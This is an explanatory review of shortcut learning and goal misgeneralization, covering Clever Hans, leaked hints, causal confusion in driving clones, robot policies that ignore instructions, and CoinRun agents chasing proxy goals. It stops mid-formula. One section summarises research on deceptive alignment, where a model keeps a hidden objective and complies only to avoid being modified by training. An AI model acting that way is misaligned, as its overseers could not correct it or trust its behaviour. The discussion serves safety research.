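# When designer-supplied features leak the answer and hide what goal an agent learned

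## How an input can give away the answer

Designers of machine-learning systems often supply help during training. A simulated robot may carry a sensor that points at its target, a game-playing agent may have an expert to follow, and a language model may learn from a copy of itself that has already been given the solution. This help can speed up learning, but it also makes the finished system harder to judge, because a system that merely follows the help can score as well as one that pursues what its designer wanted. Designers can see the difference only when the help is missing or wrong.

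Psychologists met this problem before computer scientists did. In Berlin in 1904, a horse named Clever Hans seemed to read, count and do arithmetic, tapping out his answers with a forefoot. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, in *Clever Hans*, compared questions whose answer the questioner knew with questions whose answer nobody present knew. When Hans had to tap the number on a card, he was right in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 tests when the questioner didn't. For addition, the horse's owner whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 such sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the answer. He was watching the questioners, who bent forward slightly to observe his foot and unintentionally jerked their heads up a little when the count reached the right number. Hans tapped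 while they bent and stopped at the jerk. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts how machine learning researchers borrowed his name for models that solve a task through cues nobody intended them to use.

### Agents, rewards and training distributions

Many of the systems in which this happens learn by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a loop in which an agent takes an action in an environment, receives an observation, and uses it to choose the next action. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into actions. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and training aims to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters, the numbers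 that determine what the network computes.

The agent does not need to observe the reward. The training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the policy's parameters, and the trained policy can run without receiving it.

An agent normally trains on many variants of its task, such as mazes with different walls. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls each variant a level. The training distribution is the probability of each level appearing in training. Standard training optimizes average reward over this distribution, so levels that rarely or never appear have little or no influence on the policy the agent learns.

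### Hints, privileged information and shortcuts

Here, a hint is any input or regularity that the designer supplies and that reveals the right action or the location of the goal. Some hints are permanent, like a direction sensor that stays on the robot for its whole working life. Others exist only in training. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, use the term privileged information for anything available in training but not in use. One of their examples is a program that must classify biopsy images as cancerous or not. Hospital records also contain a pathologist's written report on each old image. These reports can speed up learning, but a surgeon who needs an answer during an operation has no time to request one. For language models, *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) lists reference solutions, task-specific guidance and hindsight about the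 model's own failures as privileged information.

The risk from privileged information depends on which part of the system receives it. Vapnik and Izmailov's finished classifier takes only the image as input, so it cannot come to rely on having a report. A designer can likewise reserve the information for a teacher, a policy that the agent learns to imitate, or for a critic, a second network that estimates during training how much reward the agent will collect. The risk is greater when the agent receives the information among its own observations, because its policy can come to depend on that information directly.

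It is hard to tell from a policy's performance whether it depends on an input that gives away the answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows why with a toy network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between shape and position. Position was a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts success in training but is not what makes the behaviour right.

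At least three rules fitted the training pictures equally well. A network could go by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, which was lower for the moons because they were smaller. Geirhos and colleagues point out that no test on similar pictures can separate these rules, and that nothing in the training data marks shape as the rule people intended. The rule a network adopts depends on its inductive bias, the assumptions built into its architecture and training method. A convolutional network processes every part of a picture in the same way, so it could not have used the position shortcut.

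### When the shortcut is a goal

An agent's shortcut can be a goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a proxy goal as a reward function that favours nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training situations but radically different behaviour in some new ones. The standard example is an agent that learned to run to the place where a coin usually lay instead of to the coin.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the definition that best fits such cases. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new setting is capable of achieving the intended goal, but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. The paper provisionally counts an agent as capable of a task if it would perform the task well after a little further tuning, compared with learning the task from scratch. An agent has a goal, in this sense, if an observer can view its behaviour as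 performing the corresponding task well. This definition is purely behavioural, so it does not require the agent to represent the goal internally or desire anything.

In one experiment, Shah and colleagues trained agents in a simple grid world where an agent earned a point for each apple and lost a point whenever a monster caught it. Shields gave no points but destroyed any monster that ran into the agent. One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. When it then played for 200 steps, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples even after the monsters were gone. Another agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, long enough to include periods without monsters, and it switched to apples as it should. The reward was correct throughout, but the short episodes made "collect shields" and "collect shields while there are monsters" hard to tell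 apart.

In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent no longer acts competently in a new setting, so its behaviour is weak evidence of its goal. Shah and colleagues produced one on purpose by turning an agent's view upside down. The agent could normally navigate a three-dimensional landscape with obstacles, but now it got stuck in one spot, and its low score is no evidence that its goal was to be there.

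### One object, four rooms

An invented example illustrates these definitions. An agent stands in a hall from which it can see into four rooms. One room contains an object, and its location changes from episode to episode. The agent may enter only one room, and it earns a reward of 1 if that room contains the object. An arrow in the hall always points to the room with the object during training.

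Three possible policies differ in how they use the arrow. Policy A follows the arrow and ignores what it can see in the rooms. Policy B ignores the arrow and looks for the object. Policy C follows the arrow when there is one and looks for the object when there is none.

| Policy | Training (arrow correct) | Arrow removed | Arrow wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: follows the arrow | 100% | 25% | 0% |
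| B: looks for the object | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| C: follows the arrow, searches if there is none | 100% | 100% | 0% |

All three policies enter the same room in every training episode, so running more of these episodes or observing the policies' behavior more closely would not tell them apart.

Deleting the arrow is a removal test. Policy A has to guess among four rooms and finds the object a quarter of the time, while B and C always find it. C still obeys any arrow it sees, but this test has no arrow, so a designer who ran only this test would conclude that C pursues the object. Turning the arrow towards an empty room is a conflict test, and there C does exactly as badly as A. The removal test shows that a policy *can* find the object without help, but not what it does when the help is wrong.

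The formal definitions of Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the same answer and make the reason precise. Let $R$ be the intended goal, which pays 1 for entering the object's room, and let $\tilde R$ be the proxy goal, which pays 1 for entering the room under the arrow. A level $\theta$ cannot distinguish the two if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

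where $V$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ on that level. With a correct arrow the condition holds. With a wrong arrow it fails completely, since every policy that is optimal for the proxy enters an empty room. The missing arrow is the odd case. The proxy then pays nothing whatever the agent does, so every policy is trivially optimal for it, including those that find the object. Such a level can catch a follower of the arrow, and it catches A, but it need not catch all of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call levels that fail the condition "possibly" distinguishing for just this reason.

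A few wrong arrows in training would not necessarily help. If the arrow misleads in one episode out of a thousand, A and C still average 99.9%, and real training rarely finds the exact optimum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general version for rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose training accepts any policy whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If distinguishing levels make up at most a share $\varepsilon$ of training, then at least one acceptable policy pursues the proxy perfectly after training. That policy loses more of the intended reward the more often distinguishing levels occur in use. The theorem does not establish how likely training is to produce such a policy.

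Pfungst ran both kinds of test on Hans. For the removal test, he fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in only two of the 35 trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner, but in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could. Earlier, with smaller blinders, Hans had been right in 24% of the trials that Pfungst classed as "not seen", probably because he sometimes peered over the edge. Incomplete removal makes the subject look more capable than it is. For the conflict test, Pfungst asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent over until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six tests of this sort gave similar results. The removal test alone was enough to expose Hans because he was a policy A.

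The way a tester removes a hint matters for artificial agents too. Suppose the tester replaces the arrow with noise. If the noise is a blur that C does not treat as an arrow, C searches and scores 100%. If the noise is an arrow pointing in a random direction, it is wrong three times in four, and C drops to 25% along with A. Both methods count as removing the hint, but they would lead the tester to opposite conclusions about the same policy.

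Shah and colleagues' definition counts a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the policy is capable of the intended behaviour. Policy C searches well when there is no arrow, so it plainly could have reached the object despite the wrong arrow, and its failure is goal misgeneralization. Policy A is less clear, because it may never have learned to recognise the object. If a little tuning would teach it to, A qualifies too. If not, Shah and colleagues would attribute its failure to a lack of capability, even if it goes straight to the wrong room. An earlier definition, which relied on a formal measure of goal-directedness, had no such condition.

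### A goal in the parameters or a goal in the input

So far, this report has used "goal" to describe behaviour. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes goals inside the network. It considers a trained model that searches over possible plans, comparing them by an objective it represents internally, which can differ from the one used in training. If all the doors in a set of training mazes are red, a model that seeks doors and a model that seeks red things earn the same reward, until a maze has a blue door and a red object that is not a door.

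Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways in which such a model can take in the training objective. In internalization, training changes the parameters until the model's own objective matches the intended one. In modelling, the training objective becomes part of the model's knowledge of the world, which it can also gain from its inputs while it runs. A model can know the training objective and still have a different one, so they split the modelling case in two. In corrigible alignment, the model's own objective comes to point at whatever its knowledge identifies as the training objective. In deceptive alignment, the model keeps some other objective and complies only because it expects training to modify it otherwise.

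Hubinger and colleagues offer reasons, which they present as speculative, why training might favour either route. A model that looks up part of its objective in its surroundings has less to store, so training that favours simple models could lean towards modelling. A model with the objective already built in spends no computation working out what to pursue, so pressure for speed favours internalization. These theoretical arguments are about models that plan, but the division between what is in the parameters and what comes from the input also applies to much simpler policies. Policy B has "go to the object" in its parameters and uses its view of the rooms only to locate the object. Policy A has "go where the arrow points" in its parameters and gets the destination from the input.

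Designers often want an agent to read its goal from the input. If the arrow were an instruction meaning "go to this room, whatever is in it", then A would be the correct policy and B the faulty one. Before running a conflict test, designers need to decide which of the two conflicting things the agent should follow.

Later in 2019 Evan Hubinger proposed an experiment to test whether an agent has internalized its goal or models it from its observations. The agent is trained with the reward from its previous step included in its observations, and at test time the experimenter changes the displayed number so that it no longer matches the original reward. For example, in a longer version of the four-room task, without an arrow, the agent could visit many rooms in turn while a counter shows the reward from the last visit. The counter shows a reward for reaching the object during training, but for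 reaching an empty box at test time. An agent with a purely internalized goal should either keep going to the object, doing well by the old reward and badly by the new one, or become confused and do badly by both. An agent that purely models its goal from the display should go to the empty boxes, doing well by the new reward and badly by the old one.

Hubinger added two comparison conditions. In one, the agent never sees any reward. In the other, it sees the reward each available action would bring before it acts, which is about as strong a hint as a designer could give, since the agent need only pick the largest number. Using a display of past reward is harder because the agent has to remember what it did and connect it with what followed, so Hubinger recommended networks with some form of memory. He also suggested adding noise to the displayed reward or replacing it with an arbitrary function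 of the true reward.

Only some of the possible results would be informative. If the agent switches to the boxes, the display governs its behaviour, and if it sticks to the object while the display rewards something else, the display does not. Doing badly by both rewards is compatible with internalization, but it could also be an ordinary capability failure, since the altered display is an unfamiliar input. The experiment also cannot distinguish the corrigible and deceptive forms of modelling, because either kind of agent could have reason to follow the number on the display. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applies a related idea to language models, changing what a model believes its grader rewards instead of a number that it sees.

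An agent can also see its reward and not use it. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that received its past reward as an observation and had learned to follow a guide. When they gave it a guide that went to the wrong places, it kept following the guide even though the penalties appeared among its inputs.

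## Imitation learners that copy a brake light or ignore their instructions

Some agents learn from records of what an expert did, without a reward. In the simplest method, behavioural cloning, each record pairs an observation with the action the expert took, and a network learns to predict the action from the observation. The designer tests the network's predictions on demonstrations held back from training and, if they are accurate, uses the network in place of the expert.

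*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a hypothetical example in which two networks learn to drive from the same human. Network A sees the windscreen and the dashboard, while network B sees the same picture with the dashboard masked. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both networks predict the human's actions well, but only B drives well on the road, because A has learned to brake when the light is on. The human braked for a pedestrian, and braking turned on the light. When A drives, no human is braking to turn the light on, so A lacks the signal it learned to brake for.

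De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, or causal confusion. The cloned policy fails because it mistakes something else for the cause of the expert's actions. The brake light is a hint, like the arrow in the four-room example, but it depends on the driver's own behaviour. It therefore stops being reliable once the agent takes over, even if no tester interferes.

### Why held-out demonstrations hide the mistake

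The argument relies on a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to whatever it influences. The last observation and the last action influence every part of the current observation, but only some parts, such as the pedestrian, influence the expert's next action. The brake light doesn't influence that action but still predicts it, because a driver who was braking a moment ago has the light on and is usually still braking. The last observation and action are therefore confounders, common causes that make two things go together although neither causes the other.

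Held-out demonstrations come from the same expert, so the confounder links the light to the action in them too, and a network that relies on the light passes a check against them. When the network drives, its own actions shape what it sees next, and the link breaks. To predict what happens then, the designer would need to know what the expert would do if somebody switched the light on or off by hand. Recordings of undisturbed driving do not contain that information.

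More careful statistics on the same recordings may not help either. In MountainCar, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input carried about the expert's action. The two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the previous action, which was not a cause, carried 0.654. A common test for causes is whether an input remains informative once the previous moment is known. All three inputs then fell below 0.03 bits, so none would have been identified as a cause of the expert's behaviour.

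For their main experiments they created the leak deliberately. They trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations from MountainCar, Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and three Atari games. One network in each pair also saw the expert's previous action, as an extra number or, in the Atari games, as a digit printed on the screen. The other saw random noise in place of the number, or the unaltered screen. All the networks predicted held-out actions almost perfectly. With more demonstrations, the networks without the previous action approached the expert's reward, while those with it needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. In Pong, the network that saw the previous action had lower validation loss but also earned lower reward, so a designer who chose between the two by held-out error would have picked the worse player.

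In a second case, nobody planted the hint. De Haan and colleagues reproduce this case from work by Dequan Wang and colleagues on driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Only one of the two networks saw where the car had recently been. Perplexity measures how badly a network predicts the held-out demonstrations, so lower is better.

| | Perplexity | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
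|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The network with history predicted better but drove about half as far as the one without it. The spread in collisions is wide, and the comparison doesn't show what the network used from the history, but the pattern matches the one in Pong.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* that what misleads the policy in such cases is usually the previous action, which a network can work out from two successive frames. Suppose an expert waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. A policy that repeats the expert's last action is right at every moment except when the light changes, but when it drives on its own, it never sets off. To detect this copycat problem, they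 tested how well a separate network could predict a policy's next action from its previous nine. In all six simulated robot tasks, the clones were more predictable than the experts they imitated. Some clones trained to imitate a running robot never started to move.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the closely related inertia problem, in which a driving policy that receives its own speed as input learns that a stopped car stays stopped.

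Removing the history removes the hint, but it also removes information the policy needs. In five of Wen and colleagues' six tasks, clones that saw two frames still got more reward than clones that saw one, because a single frame did not show how fast anything was moving.

Few of these failures are goal misgeneralization. A car that never sets off is not competently pursuing a different goal, and neither is a walking robot that falls over because one knee keeps repeating its last movement.

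### Training many policies at once and choosing among them

De Haan and colleagues' remedy has two stages. The first treats the observation as a list of $n$ separate quantities, each of which may or may not be a cause of the expert's action. That gives $2^n$ possible causal graphs, and a string $G$ of $n$ zeros and ones can represent each. One network covers all of them:

$$\pi_G(X) = f_\phi([X \odot G,\; G]).$$

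At each training step, the algorithm draws a random $G$ and zeroes out the inputs that $G$ marks with a 0. It then trains the network to predict the expert's action from the remaining inputs and $G$, which shows which inputs are hidden. The finished network contains a policy for every combination of inputs, including some that use the brake light and some that ignore it.

The second stage identifies which of these policies works. In one version, the algorithm picks a $G$, runs the policy for that $G$ for a whole episode and records the total reward. It then fits a linear model that weights each input by whether episodes that used it earned more reward, and uses the weights to pick the next $G$. After enough episodes, it keeps the most probable $G$. The other version needs an expert but no reward. It collects the situations in which the policies disagree most, asks the expert what to do in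 them, and favours the policies that agree with the answers.

When it could use rewards, the method approached the performance of the networks without the leak after tens of episodes in MountainCar and Hopper, and it selected the true causes in both. On Pong and UpNDown, it matched a network that had the same compressed input but no printed digit. The demonstrations alone were not enough to determine which policy was right, so the method needed more evidence, either from acting in the environment or from asking the expert.

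Dropout is a simpler method that hides the suspect input at random during training so that the network cannot rely on it completely. De Haan and colleagues tested a version that used the same training as their own method but switched every input back on afterward. It helped in MountainCar and Hopper, though less than choosing a graph did, and among the Atari games it helped only in UpNDown. One possible reason for the limited benefit is that dropout can produce something like policy C from the four-room example, which can manage without the hint but still follows it when it is present. Wen and colleagues applied dropout to past frames, and in five of six tasks it got less reward than plain cloning from two frames.

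Choosing a graph requires inputs that separate causes from everything else, which a camera image does not provide. For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues first trained a network to compress each frame into 30 or 50 numbers, which reduced performance somewhat, and expert queries did not work there at all. When they deliberately mixed MountainCar's inputs together, the score fell from −137 to −145 when they used rewards to choose the graph, and from −140 to −165 when they used expert queries. In Wen and colleagues' Hopper task, the method scored 145, compared with 293 for plain cloning. Wen and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of separating the inputs. Their remedy trains the policy's internal features against an adversary, a second network that tries to recover the previous action from those features. It scored 1086, well short of the expert's 1780.

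Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, argue that separated inputs are not necessary in theory, and they apply graph selection directly to the image features of a simulated two-armed robot. The robot had to pass a red cube from one hand to the other while six irrelevant cubes lay in fixed places. When the researchers removed those six cubes, the success rate fell from 89% to 23% for an ordinary clone and from 96% to 82% for the version with a selected graph. With every feature switched on, as in dropout, the same network succeeded 2% of the time. This result is weak evidence against dropout in general, because random masks over more than 150,000 features would almost never have shown the network a complete image in training.

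### When copying the input is part of the exact solution

In all these cases the leaked input merely happened to predict the right action. Guo and colleagues' case, from November 2026, is stricter. They wanted to improve a large robot model on site without retraining it. A human operator takes over when the robot is about to fail, and a small network, the residual head, learns a correction to add to the large model's action. If $a_b$ is the action the base model proposed and $a_h$ is what the operator did, the head should output

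$$\Delta^* = a_h - a_b.$$

It seems natural to show the head the action it is meant to correct. But then the head can output $-a_b$ simply by copying its input with the sign flipped, which cancels the base model, and what remains to be learned is the operator's whole action $a_h$. Guo and colleagues prove that the two problems are equivalent. For any policy $f$ that predicts the operator's action from the same inputs, the correction $\Delta = f - a_b$ has exactly the same error on every example, because

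$$\Delta - \Delta^* = (f - a_b) - (a_h - a_b) = f - a_h.$$

So for any set of demonstrations, the best correction is the action of the best clone of the operator minus the base action. Collecting more demonstrations does not reduce the task to learning a small correction. With enough data the head could in principle become a good clone of the operator, but the aim was to learn from a few takeovers and build on what the large model could already do. The theorem also allows the head to be any function, so it does not prove that a particular small network will cancel the base model.

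An experiment suggests that it can. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the base model succeeded in 57.5% of trials. Adding a head that received the base action lowered success to 40.0%, and in many of the failures the gripper hovered over the target, making small movements until time ran out. With a head that received only the size of the base model's step, success rose to 95.0%. The number of trials was small, and the head that received the base action did improve the pad's coverage of the target, from 39.3% to 50.9%.

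### Robots that already know the task from the scene

Unlike the cloned driver, which relies on an input it should ignore, many recent robot policies ignore the instructions they should follow. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the alphabet soup" and outputs movements. Its developers usually start with a model pretrained on images and text, then train it to imitate demonstrations. The instruction is supposed to supply the goal, but the scene can act as a hint. If every training scene with a soup tin came with the instruction to pick up the soup, the model can infer the task from the images alone.

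Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, put this in terms of information. Let $v$ be the scene, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action. Then

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v).$$

The left side is how much information the instruction adds about the action once the scene is known. The right side is how uncertain the instruction still is given the scene. If each scene occurs with only one instruction, the right side is zero, and a policy gains nothing in training by using the instruction, though it may still do so.

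They checked this by training a policy that never received an instruction. It succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 household tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same model with instructions. They also used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark whose tasks are divided into groups. In the Object group, each target has its own arrangement of surrounding objects, and the policy without instructions succeeded 99.6% of the time. In the Goal group, ten different tasks share one scene, and the policy succeeded 9.8% of the time without instructions and 97.4% with them.

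Those policies received no language instructions. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary models use the instructions they are given. They blanked the instruction at test time for three models that had been trained with instructions. The table gives success rates with and without the instruction.

| Model | Object | Spatial | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
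| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.4% → 98.2% | 97.6% → 83.2% | 94.5% → 85.0% | 97.9% → 10.0% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 98.2% → 56.6% | 98.8% → 68.2% | 92.4% → 71.6% | 98.0% → 10.2% |
| $\pi_0$ | 98.8% → 26.8% | 96.8% → 28.0% | 85.2% → 15.6% | 95.8% → 3.4% |

OpenVLA-OFT needed no instruction when the arrangement of objects showed which task to do. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a robot that made almost the same movements when told "fdsgfdsgsd" as when told to put the salad dressing in the basket. When the experimenters removed the target object, the robot grasped at the air.

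Not every model ignores its instructions. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) found that a small model called SmolVLA succeeded in none of 500 Object episodes with a blank instruction, compared with 89.2% normally. The paper also reports 31.6% for $\pi_{0.5}$ on the Object tasks, well below Fang and colleagues' 56.6%, so the figures depend on the test set-up.

A drop in success after blanking the instruction does not show that a model follows what its instructions mean, because an empty instruction is an unfamiliar input. Wulff (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found that $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7 reacted strongly to an empty instruction but comparatively little to one that named an object not in the scene. When Grant and colleagues told $\pi_{0.5}$ *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 episodes. A policy that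 matched keywords would do the same, so this is stronger evidence that the model fails to understand "not" than that it ignores the rest of the instruction.

### Swapping the instruction

A conflict test, which keeps the scene the same but asks for something else that is possible in it, is more informative. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran an early test of this kind in *LIBERO-Plus*. They asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where the training instruction had always been to get the alphabet soup. Success fell nearly to zero, and the robots tended to go for the soup.

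In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) ran the test on a larger scale and recorded which task the robot completed. In the Goal scene, where only language identifies the task, OpenVLA-OFT carried out the swapped instruction in 97% of episodes. In the Object scenes, it carried out the swapped instruction in 0–1% of episodes and the scene's usual task in 97–100%. A single policy trained on all the groups showed the same split, so one network could follow language in one scene and ignore it in another. $\pi_{0.5}$ also followed instructions in the Goal scene, but in the Object scenes it did the instructed task 28% of the time, the usual task 30% of the time, and neither 42% of the time. The instruction still affected its behavior, but the conflict with the usual task often kept it from completing either one.

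Fang and colleagues built a benchmark of such conflicts, some with objects the robots had not handled in training. OpenVLA-OFT completed the instructed task in 0.4% of episodes and the old training task in 78.6%. For $\pi_{0.5}$ the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%. The robots often performed the old task competently instead of the instructed one, which looks like goal misgeneralization, provided they were capable of the instructed task.

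In one experiment, Fang and colleagues kept the new instructions but removed the object that the old task had used. Average success across the three models doubled, from 20.0% to 40.0%, and for $\pi_{0.5}$ it rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. This suggests that in many of its failures, $\pi_{0.5}$ was able to do what the instruction asked, but the familiar object diverted it. OpenVLA-OFT improved only from 1.1% to 14.4%, so a lack of ability may explain much more of its failure.

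They also tried to strengthen the instruction's influence without retraining the model. Their method computes one action with the instruction and one from vision alone, then exaggerates the difference between them. When a separate network computed the vision-only action, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed the old task in 36.2% of episodes, down from 60.9%, but its success on the instructed task rose only from 13.2% to 21.7%.

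A policy does not always rely on a hint that fully identifies the task. Xie and Alanwar trained OpenVLA-OFT on the Goal tasks with a coloured square in the corner of every training image, using one colour per task, so that the square alone identified the task. When the square and the instruction disagreed, the robot still followed the instruction in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for a robot trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, it did the task the square indicated only 7–8% of the time. Xie and Alanwar's explanation is that the pretrained model could already use language, so it fitted the demonstrations using the instruction before the square could influence what it learned. They tried only one kind of square and one fairly short training run, but the result differs sharply from de Haan and colleagues' Atari games, where a small digit on the screen was enough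 to spoil the policy. A designer therefore cannot tell which of two sufficient cues a policy has adopted just by checking that both were present.

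## Game players that follow a coin's usual place or an opponent's paddle

An agent that learns by trial and reward, rather than by copying an expert, can still learn to follow a useless cue. Training corrects this only if following the cue loses reward, which never happens when the cue and the reward always go together. The cue can be as ordinary as the place where an object usually lies, which a designer may not think of as help.

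In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. They adapted games from Procgen, a suite of simple video games with program-generated levels. Their agents saw the screen as pixels and normally trained on 100,000 different levels. The walls, enemies and obstacles varied widely across these levels, but the relation between the goal and some other feature of the game stayed the same.

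### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin, which ends the episode. During training, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still navigated the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end.

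An agent that runs to the end will sometimes touch a coin by accident because the coin lies in its path. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would collect a coin it could not see, so that testers would not mistake these accidents for signs that the agent was looking for coins. Agents that had trained only with the coin at the end missed visible coins somewhat less often than an agent blind to coins would have. The coin therefore had some influence on them, and "run to the right" describes most of their behaviour but not all of it.

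Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some fraction of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels was enough to make the agents miss the coin much less often, and larger fractions helped more. Under the theorem about rare distinguishing levels, training can still produce an agent that always runs right if doing so lowers its reward in only one level in fifty, but in this game training usually produced a better agent.

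"Run right" and "go to the wall at the end" also describe the same behaviour in training. To separate them, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept going right. The critic, the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates when the agent was just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The policy and the critic shared their image-processing layers and learned from the same reward, but they ended up with different proxies. A tester who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

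### Corners, colours and keys

In Maze, the agent is a mouse looking for cheese. Langosco and colleagues kept the cheese in the top-right corner throughout training, and at test time the mouse went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When they instead trained it with cheese placed at random in a region around the corner, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, by contrast, a few random coin placements greatly weakened the agent's habit of running right, possibly because running right is useless in a level where the coin could be anywhere, whereas heading towards the corner still earns a reward when the cheese is near it.

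A second version of Maze removed location as a clue by putting the goal, a yellow diagonal line, in a random place during training. At test time the maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between the colour and the shape of the training goal. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting trials in which the only way to the gem led through the line. This is goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and the training levels didn't distinguish between those two goals.

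In Keys and Chests, the agent collects keys and is rewarded only for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. This behavior is hard to explain unless the agent had come to pursue keys for their own sake.

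### Why training may settle on the proxy

An agent can learn a proxy goal only if the proxy predicts reward in training. The intended goal also predicts reward, so something else must explain why the agent learns the proxy instead. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the proxy may use features that are simpler or easier for the network to learn. An agent can run right, for instance, without recognising a coin. A proxy may also be denser, meaning that the agent achieves it more often or sooner. An agent must pick up a key before it can open a chest, so it can learn early that keys lead to reward.

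Whichever goal the agent learns first then has an advantage. Reinforcement learning strengthens actions that lead to more reward than the agent was already getting. Once an agent reaches the coin in nearly every level by running right, learning to recognise the coin brings almost no extra reward, so training does little to teach that skill.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined the choice between the gem and the line more closely. They found that visibility might explain part of the difference, because the game shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, which made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this problem and trained over 1,000 agents in it. In the first experiment, 100 agents differed only in their random seed, which determines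 a network's starting parameters and its training levels. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line.

When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, however, many of the agents preferred the line. This seems to be because computers store colour images in red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line in either the red or the green channel. An agent that uses the green channel can detect both the yellow gem and a pure green line, while one that uses the red channel can detect only the gem. Nothing in training favours either channel, and the choice can vary with the random seed.

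To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained new agents against a black background. An agent's preference for a green line over a red one accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference for the yellow gem over the red line, so the channel mattered a great deal but did not fully explain the preference. They also trained 512 agents to find a white line. Only one became capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, but a designer who trains a single agent could get that exception.

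Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite preference, with shape generally influencing agents' choices more than colour did. They trained agents in mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one such goal, and 96 more then trained on a second goal, which made 108 training histories. The researchers tested each agent on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that never appeared in training. Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to the convolutional networks they used, but Langosco and colleagues' agents also had convolutional layers. Whether colour or shape is the easier feature for such networks depends on the particular colours, shapes and pictures.

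Brown and Young also asked whether each agent's choices were consistent. They gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent picks object A over object B with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B)),$$

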